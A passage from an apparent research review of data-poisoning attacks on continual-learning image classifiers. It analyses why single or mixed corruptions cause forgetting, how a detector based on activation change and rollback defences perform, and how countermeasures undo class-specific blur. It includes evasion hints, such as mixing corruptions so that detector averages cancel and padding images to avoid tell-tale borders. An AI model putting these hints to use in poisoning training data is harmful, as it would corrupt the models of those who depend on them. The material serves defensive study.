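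Differences in how much damage each corruption does are a better explanation for the BAIT and MULTIBAIT results. To account for those results, the other four corruptions would need to do 30% to 64% as much damage as blur, averaged over all the tasks the attacker left alone, depending on the method and dataset. Differences of that size between corruptions at the same nominal severity would not be unusual.

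Pawlak and colleagues' plots of each corruption alone could give a more direct answer, but they did not tabulate the values. The caption provides one indirect clue by describing BAIT attacks as stronger than BASE attacks. For blur, BAIT was stronger only on the later tasks. BASE did nearly twice as much damage on the earlier tasks and slightly more overall. If the caption refers to overall damage, blur must be an exception, with an unusually strong effect when applied to every class, which would support dilution. If it refers only to later tasks, it gives no information about how blur ranks.

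Dilution probably accounts for some of blur's lead, since the five corruptions are unlikely to be equally strong. But it can't explain the results for the poisoned classes on CIFAR-100, where the mixture did twice as much damage as blur. If the mixture's damage were just the average of its five corruptions, the other four would have to average 37 points of damage to those classes, compared with blur's 16, while barely harming the earlier tasks.

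### One corruption shifts the network in one direction

A shared blur alters every image in a similar way, so each training step may push the network's weights in a similar direction. With five corruptions, the pushes may go in different directions and partly cancel out.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* makes a related distinction between the average effect of an attacker's alteration, called the shift, and the remaining noise, which averages zero. Its impossibility result for frequent attacks holds even when the shifts are limited in size, whereas limited zero-average noise only slows convergence, because its effects tend to cancel over many tasks. This is indirect support at best, since the convergence results cover linear models whose labels the attacker alters, and the attacks recur throughout the sequence of tasks. MULTIBASE is also not zero-average noise,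 because each class gets the same corruption every time.

#### What happens in batch normalisation

A more specific version of the idea involves batch normalisation, which the ResNets in these experiments apply between layers. During training, it rescales each channel (the output of one learned filter) to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the current batch of images.

Suppose that on clean pictures a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 before normalisation, that blur lowers its mean by 1, and that noise raises it by 1. In a batch of blurred pictures, normalisation adds 1 to every value to bring the mean back to 0. The network's later layers adjust to this, and a clean picture processed in the same way comes out 1 too high. In a batch that is half blurred and half noisy, the mean is already 0, so normalisation doesn't shift the values. The variance is 2, because the two groups lie on either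 side of the mean, so normalisation shrinks a clean picture's values to about 71% of their usual size.

Mixing corruptions can therefore replace a displacement with a milder compression, depending on which corruptions are mixed. Blur and noise have opposite effects on fine detail, but pixelation also removes detail and low contrast weakens it, so much of the displacement may remain in the mixture that Pawlak and colleagues used.

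There is good evidence that normalisation affects forgetting. *CLeAN* (2026) compared several ways of normalising tabular data that arrived in a stream, and found that the choice influenced both accuracy and forgetting from the earliest stages. For image networks, the most relevant analysis is by Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning*. They examined the running averages of mean and variance that a network collects during training and uses on test pictures. After each batch, the usual update is

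$$\hat{S} \leftarrow 0.9\,\hat{S} + 0.1\,S_{\text{batch}}.$$

After $m$ batches of a new task, the normalisation statistics the network collected before that task have a combined weight of $0.9^m$. Ten CIFAR-100 classes contain 5,000 training pictures, or about 40 batches of 128, so the weight falls to 1.5% after one pass. By the end of a blurred task, the network normalises test pictures almost entirely with statistics from blurred pictures.

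The blurred statistics could explain some of the damage just after the poisoned task, but not why it lasts. By the same arithmetic, the clean tasks that follow replace those statistics within a few passes. Yet on Tiny ImageNet, those tasks left the relative damage to earlier classes almost unchanged, so the lasting damage must be in the weights.

#### How normalisation could damage the weights

*Adapt Your Teacher* (Szatkowski, Pyla et al., 2023) describes one way this can happen under distillation. LwF's frozen copy normalises the new images with statistics from old tasks, while the model in training uses statistics from the current batch. Their outputs would therefore differ even if their weights were identical. The distillation loss penalises this difference as if it were forgetting, so training changes the weights to remove it, which overwrites what the network knew about old classes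 for no benefit.

The proposed remedy is to let the frozen copy update its normalisation statistics on the new pictures. This raised final accuracy from 27.5% to 32.2% on CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks. Four ways of training the copy's weights reached 31.2% to 31.5% when its statistics could also change, but only 27.3% to 28.2% when they were fixed. Nearly all the benefit came from updating the statistics.

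Szatkowski and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to every picture in every other task, which amounts to a repeated BASE attack. Updating the copy gave a larger advantage as the noise became more severe. They used ResNet-32, as Pawlak and colleagues did on CIFAR-100, and the same general form of distillation as LwF. Their result is the closest available evidence that a uniform corruption does damage through mismatched normalisation, but it isn't fully independent because Twardowski is an author of both studies. They also did not test a mixture of corruptions, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that several corruptions would weaken it.

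#### How well a coherent shift fits the attacks

If damage to earlier tasks depends on the average shift, BAIT should cause about half as much damage as BASE, because it leaves half the classes clean. With LwF, it caused about half as much on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, BAIT caused far more damage than BASE, so something other than the average shift must have caused most of the damage there.

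The lack of damage to other tasks under EWC on CIFAR-100 also weakly supports this explanation. EWC doesn't compare outputs with a frozen copy of the model, so mismatched normalisation can't cause damage in this way. The support is weak because accuracy on earlier classes was already low under EWC and couldn't have fallen much further.

A larger distillation weight λ, which strengthens the penalty against forgetting, moved BAIT's damage from later tasks to earlier ones. Pawlak and colleagues argue that a network that changes less is harder to poison, which fits the results on later tasks but not on earlier ones. The damage to earlier tasks may have grown simply because the network had kept more old knowledge that it could lose. But if mismatched normalisation makes the distillation loss misleading, a larger λ would also magnify the harmful corrections. Updating the frozen copy's statistics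 at both values of λ would help to separate these explanations. If the corrections are to blame, the update should reduce the damage more at λ = 10.

### Variety may act as data augmentation

Developers often apply random crops, flips or colour changes to their training pictures so that the network learns features that survive such changes. An attacker who uses five corruptions may unintentionally do the same. A feature that works on both blurred and noisy pictures is more likely to work on clean ones.

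Ordinary augmentation shows the network each class in many forms, whereas MULTIBASE shows each class in only one. This matters in joint training because, in the two-class model that Li and colleagues studied, clean accuracy rose with variety within a class but fell with differences between the classes. Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether extra variety would help a network trained on their class-specific blur. They applied further random filters to each training batch, so that pictures of the same class no longer looked uniformly blurred, although each class still had its own filter underneath. Clean accuracy fell from 18.48% without the extra filters to 9.2% with weak additional blur and 13.37% with stronger blur.

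The idea that a variety of corruptions teaches the network more general features fits the CIFAR-100 results badly. If it were right, MULTIBASE should have done less damage than BASE to the poisoned and later classes, but it did more. The idea fits the Tiny ImageNet results well, since MULTIBASE did less damage than BASE to all three groups of classes.

The number of classes that share a corruption might explain the difference. On Tiny ImageNet, MULTIBASE applies each corruption to four classes, so the network has to distinguish four classes of noisy objects, four of blurred objects, and so on. Its early layers have to extract useful detail under all five corruptions. On CIFAR-100, each corruption covers only two classes, which leaves less to learn from the objects. This explanation is only a guess, because the Tiny ImageNet experiment also used larger images and a different network. Changing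 the number of classes per corruption within one dataset could test it.

The MULTIBAIT result on CIFAR-100 is hard to explain in this way. Each corrupted class has its own corruption, so the network can recognise the class without learning anything about the object. Yet the poisoned task lost slightly less accuracy under MULTIBAIT than under BAIT.

### An easy cue may leave old features alone

The shortcut that ruins a classifier when the whole dataset is corrupted could help a network trained on a sequence of tasks retain what it has already learned. Once the shortcut has lowered the training loss, further training should change the features that old classes depend on very little. Several corruptions would then be worse for the poisoned classes and better for the earlier ones than a single corruption, as happened on CIFAR-100.

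The more information a corruption gives about the label, the more it tends to damage earlier tasks. Some of the losses below are calculated from the totals and could be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

| Attack | Information about the label | LwF, CIFAR-100 | LwM, CIFAR-100 | LwF, Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASE | 0 bits | −13.3 | −13.0 | −10.5 |
| BAIT | 1 bit | −7.1 | −7.6 | −5.5 |
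| MULTIBAIT | 2.16 bits | −3.5 | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| MULTIBASE | 2.32 bits | −3.2 | −4.3 | −1.1 |

With LwF, damage fell with each increase in information on both datasets. With LwM, only MULTIBAIT and MULTIBASE are out of order. The pattern also agrees with Pawlak and colleagues' plot, in which damage shrank as they added corruptions to BAIT one at a time.

An easy cue can't be the whole explanation, however. Clean pictures also carry no corruption cue, so the clean run has 0 bits, like BASE, and it is the baseline from which the table measures damage. Some other effect must make blurred pictures more harmful than clean ones. A coherent shift could plausibly cause that harm, while the cue could only reduce it. If the cue had no harmful effects of its own, a strong one should even cause less forgetting than clean training, but none of the attacks in the table did so.

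The order in the table also fits an explanation based on coherent shift. BASE has the largest shift, BAIT has about half as much, and the mixtures may cancel some of theirs. Among these four attacks, a more informative cue nearly always comes with a smaller average shift, so the results can't show whether the cue or the smaller shift reduced the damage.

Pawlak and colleagues' method for detecting poisoned tasks compares the network's internal activations before and after training on a task. It flagged BASE more often than BAIT, which suggests that the network changed more when it had no cue, although the two attacks also differ in how many pictures they alter. Pawlak and colleagues did not report detection results for the five-corruption attacks.

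A cue that prevents the network from learning good features should make later tasks harder to learn. This is close to Pawlak and colleagues' hypothesis about BAIT and BASE. On CIFAR-100, MULTIBASE harmed later tasks more than BASE did, as expected. But MULTIBAIT, which has a better cue than BAIT, harmed them less with both LwF and LwM. On Tiny ImageNet, both comparisons were reversed. No simple relation between the cue and later learning fits all of these results. We also lack direct evidence on whether a shortcut learned in one task persists into the next.

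### Misclassification without collapse

On CIFAR-10, BAIT did almost six times as much damage to earlier tasks as BASE. This is the clearest exception to the idea that a cue protects old classes, because BAIT's blur identifies the class completely in a two-class task, so the network's old features should hardly have had to change.

The attacked model's bias towards the clean class of the poisoned task helps to explain the difference. Pawlak and colleagues found this bias in a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model assigns pictures of each class to every other class. All test pictures are sharp, including those from other tasks, so the model probably treated their sharpness as evidence for the clean class. This bias can lower accuracy on an old class even if the features that distinguish it are intact.

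BASE doesn't favour any class in this way, because no class in the poisoned task is sharp. On the larger datasets, BAIT spreads the advantage over five or ten clean classes, which may make each of them less likely to displace an old class. But MULTIBAIT leaves the same number of classes clean, so the bias towards clean classes alone doesn't explain why MULTIBAIT did less damage than BAIT.

Pawlak and colleagues also plotted the model's outputs on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures with t-SNE, a technique that arranges complex data in two dimensions so that similar items tend to stay close together. The plots led them to reject the possibility that poisoning makes the model give nearly the same output for everything. They instead describe a subtle shift that causes the model to misclassify clean pictures, with small misalignments that carry over into later tasks and slightly distort the boundaries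 between classes.

This agrees with the confusion matrix, since a model can keep the classes apart and still mislabel them. But t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the plots can't show how much the features changed. Pawlak and colleagues made them only for BAIT on CIFAR-10. The plots are evidence against total collapse there, but they provide little evidence about BASE on larger datasets, where the damage to earlier tasks may have a different cause.

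### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Testing the explanations would require attacks that separate the effects of strength, direction, variety and information about the class. Pawlak and colleagues' setting would be a good place to start, with LwF on CIFAR-100 and ten classes in the poisoned task.

The experimenter would first run BASE with each corruption alone and adjust the severities until each did about the same damage to earlier tasks. Matching them by how hard the pictures are to recognise would be easier, but equally unrecognisable pictures might cause different amounts of forgetting. Matching the damage would rule out the possibility that MULTIBASE is weaker only because blur is stronger than the other corruptions.

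Other runs would then change how the corruptions relate to the classes. The table shows the damage to earlier tasks expected from each explanation if it alone were true, compared with the damage from a single corruption of the same strength on all classes.

| Poisoned task | Blur is stronger | Coherent shift | Augmentation | Easy cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five corruptions divided among the classes | Same | Less | A little less | Less |
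| Ten corruptions, one per class | Same | Less | A little less | Much less |
| Five corruptions at random, whatever the class | Same | Less | Much less | Same |
| Ten blurring filters from one family, one per class | Same | Nearly the same | A little less | Much less |
| The same ten filters at random, whatever the class | Same | Nearly the same | Less | Same |

The filters would be like those of Sadasivan and colleagues, with the same size and blur parameter. Giving each class its own filter would apply their attack to a sequence of tasks for the first time. This would make the cue as informative as possible, while the shift would stay fairly coherent because all ten filters blur the picture. If damage to earlier tasks were much lower than with one shared filter, an easy cue would be the best explanation. If it hardly changed, the direction of the shift would probably matter more.

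Two further measurements would help explain the gap. If mismatched normalisation causes it, updating the frozen copy's normalisation statistics, as Szatkowski and colleagues did, should reduce BASE's damage more than MULTIBASE's. Both teams used the same software framework, FACIL, so this should take little new code. The second measurement is to retrain only the network's final layer on clean pictures of all classes after the last task. If accuracy on the earlier classes recovered, their features had survived and the attack had mainly changed how the network assigned labels. A company that keeps no old pictures couldn't repair its model this way, but researchers can use the full dataset to diagnose the damage.

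The most useful addition would be the random mixture of five corruptions, which keeps the corruptions and proportions of MULTIBASE but removes the link between corruption and class. If the mixture damaged earlier tasks as much as the matched single corruptions do, the weakness of MULTIBASE would come from its class cue. If it did as little damage as MULTIBASE, the cue would not be needed to explain the weakness, and a smaller average shift or an augmentation effect would be a more likely cause.

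## Which strategy is harder to detect and to undo?

When a single corruption such as blur is applied to a whole batch, comparing the batch with earlier data can expose it, but comparing classes within the batch can't, because they are all equally degraded. Multiple corruptions that differ by class stand out when someone compares the classes, though a program that averages over the batch may miss them.

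| Check | Strategy that should be more exposed | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person looks at single pictures | Neither, if the corruptions are equally visible | Size of the alteration, for class-specific blur |
| A person compares classes | Several corruptions, or one on half the classes | Argument only |
| The company checks validation accuracy | Neither, unless it has clean pictures | All four attacks |
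| A program measures how much training changed the network | Probably one corruption on all classes | BASE and BAIT |

### What a person would notice

Each picture has only one corruption under either strategy, so an inspector can't tell from a single picture which strategy the attacker chose. Whether the picture looks suspicious at all depends on the type and severity of the corruption. Blur looks like an ordinary photographic fault, and noise could come from poor light, but coarse pixelation is harder to explain. An attacker who uses five corruptions therefore risks discovery through the most suspicious of them.

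Kim and Sandoval-Segura describe the class-specific blur as noticeable. It changed the most altered colour value in a picture by an average of 54% of the full range, compared with 3% for most of the faint-noise methods they measured. Such distances are only a rough guide to visibility, since changing one conspicuous pixel produced a larger maximum, 68%, but left the rest of the picture intact. Pawlak and colleagues did not test whether people notice their corruptions.

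Sadasivan and colleagues argue that people can't always tell whether a blurred picture is poisoned, because real datasets contain pictures blurred by movement, weather or faulty cameras. They concede that someone might notice if an entire dataset is blurred. A faulty camera is a much more plausible explanation for BASE, where every class has the same fault, than for BAIT, because it would not blur frogs and leave trucks sharp.

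A small sample is enough to expose MULTIBASE. Suppose a checker looks at ten pictures from one class and finds noise in all of them, while pictures from other classes have other faults. If the five corruptions had occurred independently of the class, the chance of all ten pictures having the same one would be $(1/5)^9$, or about one in two million. A link between class and picture quality can be innocent, for example if one photographer supplied all the pictures of fish, but few innocent causes would match five different faults to the labels without exception.

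The class-specific filters of Sadasivan and colleagues are less obvious than MULTIBASE in such a comparison because they blur every class by roughly the same amount. A person might see only a uniformly blurry dataset.

For standard corruptions, a company could automate the comparison by training a network to identify the corruption, as Nam and colleagues did with about 98% accuracy, and counting how often each corruption occurs in each class. Under MULTIBASE, the counts would correlate with the labels. Under BASE, they would be the same for every class, so the company would have to judge whether uniform blur was suspicious in itself.

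### Why validation accuracy hides the attack

After training on new data, a company usually checks the model on a validation set, a part of the data held out of training. A supplier who corrupts the whole batch also corrupts the validation set. The validation pictures then contain the same blur, or the same link between corruption and class, as the training pictures, so the model handles them well.

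Pawlak and colleagues point out two further difficulties in continual learning. The company has no pictures from earlier tasks, so it can check only the current task. It also doesn't know what accuracy to expect on classes it has never trained on.

The paper plots validation accuracy for LwF on CIFAR-100 without listing the values, and describes it as reasonable under all the attacks. Clean test accuracy nearly matched validation accuracy on a clean task but was well below it on a poisoned one. Just after the poisoned task, clean test accuracy on that task was 64.4% under BASE, 52.2% under BAIT and 37.1% under MULTIBASE.

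The order was different on Tiny ImageNet, where both five-corruption attacks left the new classes in better condition:

| Attack | Clean test accuracy just after the poisoned task | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% | |
| BASE | 43.5% | −32.3 |
| BAIT | 45.2% | −30.6 |
| MULTIBASE | 64.2% | −11.6 |
| MULTIBAIT | 65.8% | −10.0 |

A class-dependent corruption can raise validation accuracy when the validation images come from the poisoned dataset, because they contain the shortcut too. Sadasivan and colleagues' networks scored 99.91% on images blurred with the matching filters, compared with 94.66% for clean training. A trainer who set aside part of their blurred dataset for validation would see a similarly high score, so a company that checks only for low scores would think the poisoned dataset was unusually good. A shared blur doesn't help a network tell the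 new classes apart, so validation accuracy under BASE is more likely to be slightly low.

A few trustworthy pictures of the new classes would make this check much more useful. With 100 clean pictures, ten from each class, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five percentage points. If validation accuracy were near the usual 79% on CIFAR-100, the company would easily notice that the model scored only 37% on these pictures after MULTIBASE. The 64% under BASE would be about three standard errors below the validation accuracy, still noticeable but easier to dismiss. On Tiny ImageNet, BASE would be easier to notice than MULTIBASE.

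Even this check covers only the new classes, but BASE did most of its additional damage on CIFAR-100 to the old ones. A company without pictures of the old classes could approve the new task without knowing that the model had become worse at everything it learned before.

### A detector that measures change in the network

Pawlak and colleagues propose a detector that needs no clean pictures of the new classes. It measures how much the network's internal activations change while the network trains on a task, and flags the task if they change more than they did on an early task that the company trusts.

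They call the method task-vector detection. In earlier work by Ilharco and colleagues, a task vector was the difference between a network's weights before and after training. Pawlak and colleagues' written algorithm compares activations instead, in these steps:

1. Choose a clean task near the start of the sequence. In the experiments this was the second task, which has ten classes like the later ones.
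2. Save the network, train it on the task, and save it again.
3. Run the task's pictures through both versions and average the activations in each layer over all the pictures.
4. Measure the distance between the two averages in each layer, then add up the distances from the first layer to the last.
5. Plot the running total against the layer number. Draw a line from the first point to the last and measure its angle above the horizontal.
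6. Repeat with different random seeds and combine the angles into one threshold, α, for example by taking the largest.
7. Measure the corresponding angle, β, for each later task, and flag the task if β is greater than α.

The angle is simpler than it sounds. If $d_\ell$ is the distance in layer $\ell$ and the network has $L$ layers, plotted one unit apart, then

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{d_2 + d_3 + \dots + d_L}{L-1}.$$

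The arctangent is an increasing function and $L$ is the same for every task, so comparing angles is equivalent to comparing the sums of the distances. The detector flags a task when the network's average activations moved further than they did on the trusted task.

It therefore responds to any large change, not just corruption. A harmless task with unusual pictures, such as drawings after a series of photographs, could also trigger it. Pawlak and colleagues took all their clean tasks from CIFAR-100, whose classes have similar picture quality, so false alarms may be more common on varied commercial data. The method also fails if the trusted task was poisoned, because the threshold would then be too high.

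#### How many attacks it caught

The detector caught more BASE attacks than BAIT attacks. The preprint gives percentages, from which the counts in this table can be worked out:

| Threshold | BASE attacks caught | BAIT attacks caught | False alarms on clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest clean angle | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 of 45 |
| 90th percentile | 17 of 20 (85%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1 of 45 |
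| Largest angle minus the interquartile range | 19 of 20 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 45 |
| 75th percentile | 19 of 20 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9 of 45 |

(The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the clean angles.)

Pawlak and colleagues write that 92% of the tasks in their test were clean and 8% were poisoned, but their results don't fit that split. With the largest clean angle as the threshold, the detector was right on 97.8% of clean tasks and 60% of BAIT attacks. A 92/8 split would give an overall accuracy of 94.8%, whereas they report 86.2%. If $p$ is the share of poisoned tasks, the reported figures require

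$$97.8(1-p) + 60p = 86.2,$$

so $p$ is about 31%. The smallest whole numbers that reproduce the overall accuracies are 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones.

The difference between BASE and BAIT thus rests on a few cases. If both attacks were equally easy to detect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 16 against 12 about 30% of the time, and one at least as large as 17 against 14 about 45% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. A fifth threshold, the largest angle plus the interquartile range, gives stronger evidence. It produced no false alarms and caught 16 BASE attacks but at most 4 BAIT attacks. BASE is therefore probably easier to detect, though how much easier is uncertain. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of altered classes, since BAIT changes only half of them.

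The share of tasks that are poisoned also affects how far a company could trust an alarm. In a test with 20 poisoned tasks and 45 clean ones, 16 of the 17 alarms for BASE at the largest clean angle were correct. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 76% of alarms would be correct if 8% of tasks were poisoned, and fewer than 4% would be correct if one task in a thousand were poisoned.

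#### What to expect for several corruptions

The preprint's detection tables cover only BASE and BAIT, so they don't compare one corruption with five. The detector's design suggests that MULTIBASE would be harder to catch than BASE. Step 3 averages activations over all pictures, so if training moves the activations for blurred and noisy pictures in opposite directions, the movements partly cancel. MULTIBASE also did less damage to earlier classes, which may mean it changed the network less.

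MULTIBASE could be easier to detect than BAIT because it alters twice as many pictures, but this is only a guess. A company could guard against cancellation by averaging within each class and comparing the classes separately. That version should expose MULTIBASE more than the original does, though its averages would be noisier.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes a related defence for attacks that occur rarely. It compares consecutive learning updates and treats a task as suspicious if its update doesn't fit. A second defence, for noise of limited size, makes the model less sensitive to the features that attackers can most easily exploit. Like Pawlak and colleagues' detector, the first defence is probably better at spotting an attack that moves the model strongly in one direction than one whose effects partly cancel.

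### Rolling back a poisoned task

Pawlak and colleagues recommend a three-step defence. The company saves the network's weights as a checkpoint before each new task, then runs the detector after training. If the detector flags the task, the company restores the checkpoint and skips to the next task.

Restoring the checkpoint removes all the damage to earlier classes, whether the attacker used one corruption or five. The company can therefore undo both strategies equally well, but is more likely to detect one than the other. After the checkpoint is restored, the model never learns the new classes unless the company can get clean pictures of them elsewhere. The same happens after a false alarm, so a supplier's honest but unusual data might never be accepted. Pawlak and colleagues measured how often the detector was right, but not the final accuracy of a model that went through the whole procedure.

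How soon the company discovers the attack affects how hard it is to undo more than the choice of corruptions does. If the company discovers it two tasks later, it can go back to the clean checkpoint from before the attack, but it loses the two later tasks and has to train on them again. A company that uses exemplar-free methods because it isn't allowed to keep old data can't retrain on those tasks.

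### Detecting class-specific filters

When the attacker alters an entire dataset, the trainer has no earlier task to compare it with and no clean checkpoint to restore, and must recognise the alteration from the images themselves.

Li and colleagues noticed that class-specific filtering leaves dark borders. Their detector sums the red, green and blue values separately along each of a picture's four edges, giving twelve numbers. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, then uses these numbers to classify the picture as filtered or unfiltered.

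The test used 50,000 pictures divided evenly among six kinds of unlearnable data. Three kinds used class-specific filters, and the other three used other alterations, mostly faint noise. The detector classified an average of 89.2% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on a 20-class selection from ImageNet, where guessing would have given 50% on either. The test contained no clean pictures, so these figures measure how well the detector separates filtered pictures from other poisoned ones. It would probably separate filtered pictures from clean ones about as well, because faint noise hardly changes the brightness of an edge.

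The dark border most likely comes from how the program filters the picture. At the edge, part of a 3-by-3 filter lies outside the picture, where software commonly fills in zeros. With typical weights for a blur parameter of 0.3, an edge pixel loses about a third of its brightness on average, and about 60% if the filter's large weight falls outside. An attacker could avoid the border by extending the picture with copies of its outermost pixels before filtering.

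A trainer also cannot tell from the dark border alone whether the filter depends on the class. A dataset with one filter shared by all classes is nearly harmless, but it would have dark borders too, and the detector should flag it just as readily. To tell the two apart, the trainer would have to compare the borders, or the blur itself, between classes.

Li and colleagues mention an earlier detector by Zhu, Yu and Gao that separates clean pictures from unlearnable ones. However, it was designed for noise of limited size and doesn't identify filtered pictures as a separate type.

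### Why adversarial training and random blurring failed

Sadasivan and colleagues tried several ways of recovering the accuracy lost to their class-specific blur, and none came close to the accuracy of training on clean images. The most important was adversarial training, which works well against most kinds of faint noise. Each training step finds the small change to each picture that increases the loss most, then trains the network on the changed picture. This makes the network less likely to rely on any feature that a small change can erase.

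Adversarial training with changes of up to 4 steps out of 255 in each colour value raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise from 13.20% to 88.62%, close to the 89.51% it reaches on clean data. With class-specific blur, it raised accuracy only from 18.48% to 44.40%. Accuracy on the blurred data fell to 32.85% when the limit was 8 steps and to 19.32% when it was 16. Limiting the size of the change over the whole picture instead of in each colour value gave at most 51.19%.

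The failure makes sense given the size of the blur. Error-minimising noise changes each colour value by at most 8 steps, so changes of 4 steps can disrupt it. The values that blur affects most change by about 138 steps on average, mostly along the edges of objects. Adversarial changes large enough to mask the blur would also hide the object.

Adding random blur lowered accuracy instead of raising it, as the previous section described. A short calculation suggests why. A filter multiplies each spatial frequency $f$ in a picture by some factor, $K_1(f)$ for class 1 and $K_2(f)$ for class 2. If the trainer then applies the same extra filter $M$ to every picture in a batch, the ratio between the classes is

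$$\frac{M(f)\,K_1(f)}{M(f)\,K_2(f)} = \frac{K_1(f)}{K_2(f)}.$$

The extra filter cancels out, so the cue survives within each batch, but every picture loses more detail. If Sadasivan and colleagues drew a separate filter for each picture, the ratio would vary, but the extra blur would still remove detail the network needs to recognise objects.

Another defense was meant to reverse the blur by adversarially training a separate correcting filter for each class to increase the loss. The best version, with 5-by-5 filters, reached 46.21% accuracy.

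Common data augmentation helped little. Accuracy was 25.53% with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, and 25.80% with cutout, which masks part of each picture. Automatically selected transformations reached 34.09%. Converting the pictures to greyscale gave only 20.12%, though it had raised accuracy to 70.76% for one kind of optimised noise. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that their blur was robust to defences designed specifically against it. Later work has overturned that conclusion with methods that disrupt the link between blur and class without recovering the original pictures.

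### Countermeasures that disrupt the cue

Li and colleagues based their countermeasure, COIN, on their finding that clean accuracy rises when blurs vary more within a class and less between classes. For every pixel, COIN draws random horizontal and vertical displacements of up to two pixels, then replaces the pixel with a weighted average of the four pixels around the displaced position. Neighbouring pixels get different displacements, so no single filter describes the result, and two pictures of the same class no longer have the same blur.

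COIN raised the average accuracy of four types of network on blurred CIFAR-10 from 24.92% to 72.41%. Adversarial training was the best of the 11 other defences in that test, with 47.04%. COIN also raised accuracy from about 41% to between 72% and 73% on two new kinds of class-specific blur, one horizontal and one vertical. With larger displacements, the distortion began to destroy the objects.

COIN had almost no advantage over adversarial training on large pictures. On 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet pictures in 100 classes, COIN raised average accuracy from 22.60% to 37.48%, compared with 36.60% for adversarial training. One possible reason is that the filters used on these pictures are nine pixels wide, so COIN disturbs them less by moving pixels by at most two.

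Kim and Sandoval-Segura combined two ordinary image operations. They first sharpened each picture by multiplying every pixel by about 2.5 and subtracting about 0.375 times each of its four direct neighbours, varying these numbers slightly at random. They then removed the picture's high spatial frequencies. On CIFAR-10 they kept the lowest 30% along each axis, which is about a tenth of all the frequency components.

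| Treatment of the blurred training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Frequency filtering | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening and frequency filtering | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening and frequency filtering | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |
| (Clean training pictures) | 94.34% | 74.41% | 81.76% |

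Kim and Sandoval-Segura designed the random sharpening to break the link between filters and labels, but fixed sharpening, which treats every class alike, did nearly as well when combined with frequency filtering. On CIFAR-10, the randomness added about 6 points, while combining sharpening with frequency filtering added more than 35 points over either one alone.

Frequency filtering removes high frequencies, and with them much of the difference between classes. For example, one of the attacker's filters might have its large weight in the centre and another in a corner, with all the other weights set to their average of 0.15. For stripes one pixel wide, the first filter preserves about 18% of the contrast and the second about 59%, so the network can easily tell the two filters apart. The finest stripes that survive frequency filtering are about three and a half pixels wide, and for these the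 figures are 85% and 77%. Frequency filtering also removes detail from the objects. On ImageNet-100, the best setting left about as much detail as a picture 11 pixels wide, which may explain why accuracy stayed near 43%.

Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of image transformations. Their procedure adds one transformed copy of the training set at a time and keeps it only if accuracy on clean test pictures improves. Most of their experiments used other kinds of unlearnable data, but they also tested class-specific blur on CIFAR-10. A VGG16 network, an older convolutional design, scored 10.56% without treatment. Cropping the pictures, expanding their bright areas and applying standard augmentation raised this to 43.35%.

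A longer series of operations reached 77.36%. It included cropping one pixel from every side, randomly increasing contrast, brightness, saturation and sharpness, reducing the number of colours, and occasionally converting to greyscale. Hapuarachchi and colleagues found cropping effective because much of the alteration was in the background. The dark border that Li and colleagues detected offers a more specific explanation. A 3-by-3 filter darkens only the outermost row of pixels, and the crop removes that row.

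These accuracies somewhat overstate what a real trainer could achieve. Hapuarachchi and colleagues chose transformations by their effect on clean test accuracy, and they generally started from pretrained networks, which recover part of the lost accuracy even without the transformations. Li and colleagues also chose the size of COIN's displacements by comparing the resulting accuracies. A trainer with no clean labelled pictures would have to guess these settings.

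#### Repaired data compared with a shared blur

Class-specific blur on CIFAR-10 is now much easier to undo than Sadasivan and colleagues expected, but the best of these countermeasures still leaves accuracy about 16 points below clean training. A network trained on images that all had the same filter reached 90.47% accuracy without any countermeasure. A publisher who wants to protect a dataset would therefore still do better with class-specific filters, even against a trainer who knows these countermeasures.

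Frequency filtering and COIN both remove detail, so a trainer who applies them to a dataset with a shared blur could reduce accuracy more than the blur did. It is therefore worth checking first whether the blur differs between classes, which Li and colleagues' edge detector doesn't measure.

#### Mixed kinds of corruption

The experiments with these three countermeasures on class-specific blur used one general type of filter at a time. The five corruptions in MULTIBASE and MULTIBAIT change images in different ways. Frequency filtering should remove much of the noise and some of the compression artifacts, but it would leave low contrast untouched, because lowering contrast weakens all frequencies by the same proportion. Randomly changing contrast, as in Hapuarachchi and colleagues' longer series, could hide that cue but would do little about pixelation.

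A trainer facing a mixture of corruptions would probably need a separate random change for each kind, and each change would remove some detail. Identifying the corruptions first would lose less detail, because the trainer could then sharpen the blurred classes, smooth the noisy ones and raise the contrast of the faded ones. But imperfect repairs might leave a new class-specific mark, since each class would be processed differently. Testing this would require comparing accuracy on clean pictures after class-by-class repair with accuracy after applying the same random changes to every class.

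## How much of the data must be corrupted, and how strongly?

An attacker can target just a few classes but has to corrupt nearly every training picture in them, because a modest share of clean pictures is usually enough to protect a class. Severity matters less, as long as the corruption isn't very weak. The evidence on partial poisoning with class-specific alterations comes from joint training. In continual learning, Pawlak and colleagues varied the share of corrupted pictures only for single-corruption attacks.

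### Whole classes or scattered pictures

Yu and colleagues poisoned parts of CIFAR-10 with their faint noise, designed to be easy to separate by class, in two experiments. In one, they altered every training picture in one, three or five classes. In the other, they altered a percentage of pictures chosen at random from all ten classes. The overall figures below for whole classes are calculated from the class accuracies they reported.

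| Altered pictures | Share of training set | Altered classes | Other classes | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
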